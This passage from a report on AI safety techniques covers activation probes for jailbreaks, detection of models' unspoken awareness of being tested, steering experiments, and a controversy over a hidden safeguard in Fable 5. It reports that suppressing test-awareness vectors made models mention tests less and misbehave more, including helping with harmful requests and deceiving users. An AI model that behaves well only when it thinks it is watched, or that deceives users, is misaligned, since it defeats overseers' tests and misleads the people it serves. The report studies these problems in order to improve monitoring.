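| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% or less | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks that a model had rewritten | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe misses almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only 1/9,000 of the average. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the harmless tokens still outnumber the harmful ones. The selected probe takes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so the length of the prompt doesn't dilute the signal.

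Taking the maximum score can cause false alarms on longer prompts, because they give harmless tokens more chances to score highly. One probe that kept the highest-scoring single tokens caught every attack in long prompts, but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. None of the designs was best on every kind of data.

The selected probe's overall error was 2.64%, close to Flash's 2.04%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. That figure doesn't show some high miss rates because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but a probe can then miss 42% of one kind of attack and still have a low overall error. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

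Even a probe this good needs a second stage when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is a short attack, then out of a million prompts the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and use a language model to classify the rest. With Flash as the second stage, this made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in the errors is large.

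### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Evaluation awareness is much harder to detect with confidence than a cyberattack request, because people can label the request but not the moment when a model recognises a test. Probes for evaluation awareness in open models may have been detecting the format of test questions instead.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two ways of looking for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words. One is a difference-in-means vector, the mean activation on prompts that present a situation as a test minus the mean on prompts that don't. The other is an activation verbaliser, which turns an activation into a short description in ordinary language. The researchers applied the verbaliser just before each of the model's replies and had a language model judge whether the description mentioned a test.

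The replies came from an automated audit, in which one model puts another through invented situations, such as a threat of shutdown. The researchers removed audits in which the model was told it was in a test. Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unspoken. In a control set of about 2,700 turns from real use of the company's coding tool, only seven (0.3%) showed any. This suggests that false signs of awareness are rare in coding sessions, but those sessions are much less dramatic than the audits, and Anthropic notes that false signs might be more common in real high-stakes situations.

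The two detectors also agreed only weakly. For Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, Anthropic added a third measure by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three measures distinguished audits from real use and gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios. But the correlations between them were small, and they disagreed most about audits built from real coding sessions. The probes gave these audits about the same scores as ordinary use, while the verbaliser and the model's own answers gave them much higher scores. The measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be poor. The 7.6% is therefore best treated as the result of one measure.

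### Suppressing the awareness to see what changes

Developers can't determine from detection alone whether a model's awareness of being tested or monitored affects its behaviour, so Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from three vectors and ran the audit again. One vector contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that act differently when watched with agents that don't. As controls, the researchers used vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

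They applied each vector at every layer, at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average norm of the activations in the middle layer. Stronger steering began to produce odd or broken text. A strength of 0.1 is small at any one layer, but the additions accumulate in the residual stream.

Suppressing the vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests. The model also deceived users more and cooperated more with harmful instructions from the operator, but these increases were smaller, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, did without steering.

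These results suggest that the model behaves slightly better when it recognises a test, but the vectors may represent more than test awareness. Anthropic later acknowledged that a similar vector, which contrasts a test with a conversation, may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. A friendlier model might help with harmful requests more often for reasons unrelated to testing.

The experiment on Mythos 5 makes this problem clearer. The researchers used a strength of only 0.01, 200 scenarios chosen partly because they often led the model to mention tests, and five control vectors:

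| Vector suppressed | Mentions of being in a test | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Acting differently when watched | clear fall | clear rise |
| Being monitored | no significant fall | rise |
| Test rather than conversation | no more than controls | no more than controls |
| Unrelated pairs of sentences | no consistent change | rises comparable to or smaller than the top row |

Only the first vector reliably reduced mentions of tests. The controls did not, so that effect is specific to the vector. The rise in misaligned behaviour is not clearly specific, because suppressing an unrelated direction could produce a similar rise. Some of the rise may come simply from disturbing the model, which weakens the inference that the model had behaved well because it was aware of being tested.

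In the conversations that changed most, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested does more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one. The same doubt about the controls applies to this hypothesis.

A related experiment on a somewhat different version of Mythos 5 gave a clearer result. In some training tasks, another model grades the code that the model writes. Researchers often found signs with the verbaliser that the model expected this, but they found no feature for awareness of a grader with sparse autoencoders. Steering away from the representations found with the verbaliser reduced three presentation habits, such as flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, and lowered the model's reward. The vector aimed most specifically at exploiting the grader lowered the reward most. The effects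 were mostly superficial, and the researchers saw no large rise in misaligned behaviour.

In its risk assessment for Mythos 5, Anthropic cited the steering results as one of several reasons to think that evaluation awareness hadn't seriously undermined its safety tests. The other reasons included audits run in real coding environments and the absence of frequent or new kinds of concerning behaviour in internal use. The steering results are suitable only as supporting evidence, because the strong effects of the control vectors would leave a serious gap in the argument if it relied on steering alone.

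#### The later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 relies on reading the activations. A Claude model with access to a verbaliser reviewed conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the new model. When the model under review seemed to recognise a test, it sometimes behaved well and sometimes took a forbidden action anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Because the conversations were selected for being concerning, they can't show how common either pattern is. The section on the model's internals includes no experiment that suppresses this awareness of being tested.

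*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means the reviewer connected the awareness to a particular choice the model made. These percentages aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which was based on single turns and didn't require that connection.

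The main complaint in cheema's post is that the 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness of being tested has on behaviour. The criticism is fair, even though the scoring mentions the model's choices. A reviewer who reads "this is a test" in the activations just before a refusal can't tell whether the model would have refused without that awareness. Finding out requires an intervention, or a comparison with equally serious situations that the model takes to be real.

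### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier AI systems, citing concern about speeding up AI development as a whole. The original system card listed steering vectors among the methods, and users would not see when a limit applied. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

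The safeguard drew immediate criticism. Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software and AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research its maker dislikes. Interconnects accepted the filters for biology and cybersecurity, which notify users when they apply, but called the limits on AI development the damaging part of the release. By June 11, Anthropic had revised the safeguard and the card. A classifier now detects work on frontier language models, such as designing chips or building systems for pretraining. In the company's apps, an Opus model then answers the request, and the app notifies the user of the switch. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged a fallback.

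This objection is about secrecy, and it would apply even if the steering had worked perfectly. A researcher who pays for a model's best answer and unknowingly gets a worse one can draw false conclusions from it. The reversal is therefore not evidence that the steering failed. The 0.03% estimate is of how much traffic the interventions would reach, so it is not evidence of how well they worked. Judging the steering would require knowing how much less useful the altered answers were to someone building a frontier model, and whether the same vectors damaged answers to innocent questions.

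Secrecy makes the second of those harder to find out. Users who see a notice can complain that the classifier was wrong, but users who get a subtly worse answer may blame the question or the model, or not blame anything. The replacement is also less technically demanding, because the classifier only has to recognise the topic, and a model that Anthropic has already tested then writes the whole answer.

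### What a safety argument needs from each

A developer can plan for a detector's mistakes by adding a second detector, but the share of attacks caught depends on how the two are combined. Suppose a probe catches 95% of attacks, a classifier catches 90%, and their misses are independent. If the classifier runs only on what the probe flags and makes the final decision, the system catches 85.5%. If both run on everything and either can block, the system catches 99.5% but uses more compute and raises more false alarms.

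The classifier in the second stage of a cascade corrects the probe's false alarms much better than its misses, because an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches it. A developer can keep misses rare by setting the probe's threshold low, as Anthropic does. Any attack that still gets through must be caught outside the cascade, for example by the model's own training to refuse, a later review of flagged accounts, or a bounty for people who report jailbreaks.

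A developer whose safety argument relies on a detector needs to know its miss rate on attacks from people trying to evade it and its false-alarm rate on real traffic, both measured at the threshold used in the product. Either rate can look excellent if the other is ignored. If the argument also relies on a second check, the developer needs evidence that the two miss different attacks. Neither AUROC nor a scaling law for probes provides any of this, though a scaling law can help the developer forecast a probe's error on the next model before training it. The developer has to repeat the tests for each new model, because the probe reads that model's activations.

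Steering is harder to back up with a second safeguard, because it changes the answer itself. A classifier could catch steered answers that are still dangerous, but it would be much worse at detecting a calculation or piece of advice that steering had made slightly wrong. An argument that relies on steering in a product therefore needs evidence that steering changes the behaviour in free text, both in ordinary use and under attack, and changes it more than random pushes of the same size do. It also needs tests of the abilities and safety behaviours that steering should leave unchanged, on questions that were not used to choose its strength. Such tests are hard to pass. In Raj's experiments, most settings that met the strictest limit on lost accuracy failed it on new questions.

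When developers steer a model only to test it, side effects harm no user but can still invalidate the conclusion. If behaviour changes, developers need controls to show that the intended feature caused the change. If it doesn't, they need to show that steering actually suppressed the feature. For one of the vectors in Mythos 5, the fall in mentions of tests is partial evidence of suppression. The vector that contrasted a test with a conversation produced no such fall, so its lack of effect on misbehaviour is almost no evidence about whether awareness of being tested matters.

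Even a well-controlled result would cover only the part of the representation that the vector captures, in the version of the model that researchers steered. It could support the claim that suppressing this direction by a given amount changed misbehaviour by no more than a given amount. Showing that the model behaves the same when it represents an interaction as real rather than a test would also require evidence from real use, including the rare, high-stakes situations for which Anthropic says it lacks comparable records.
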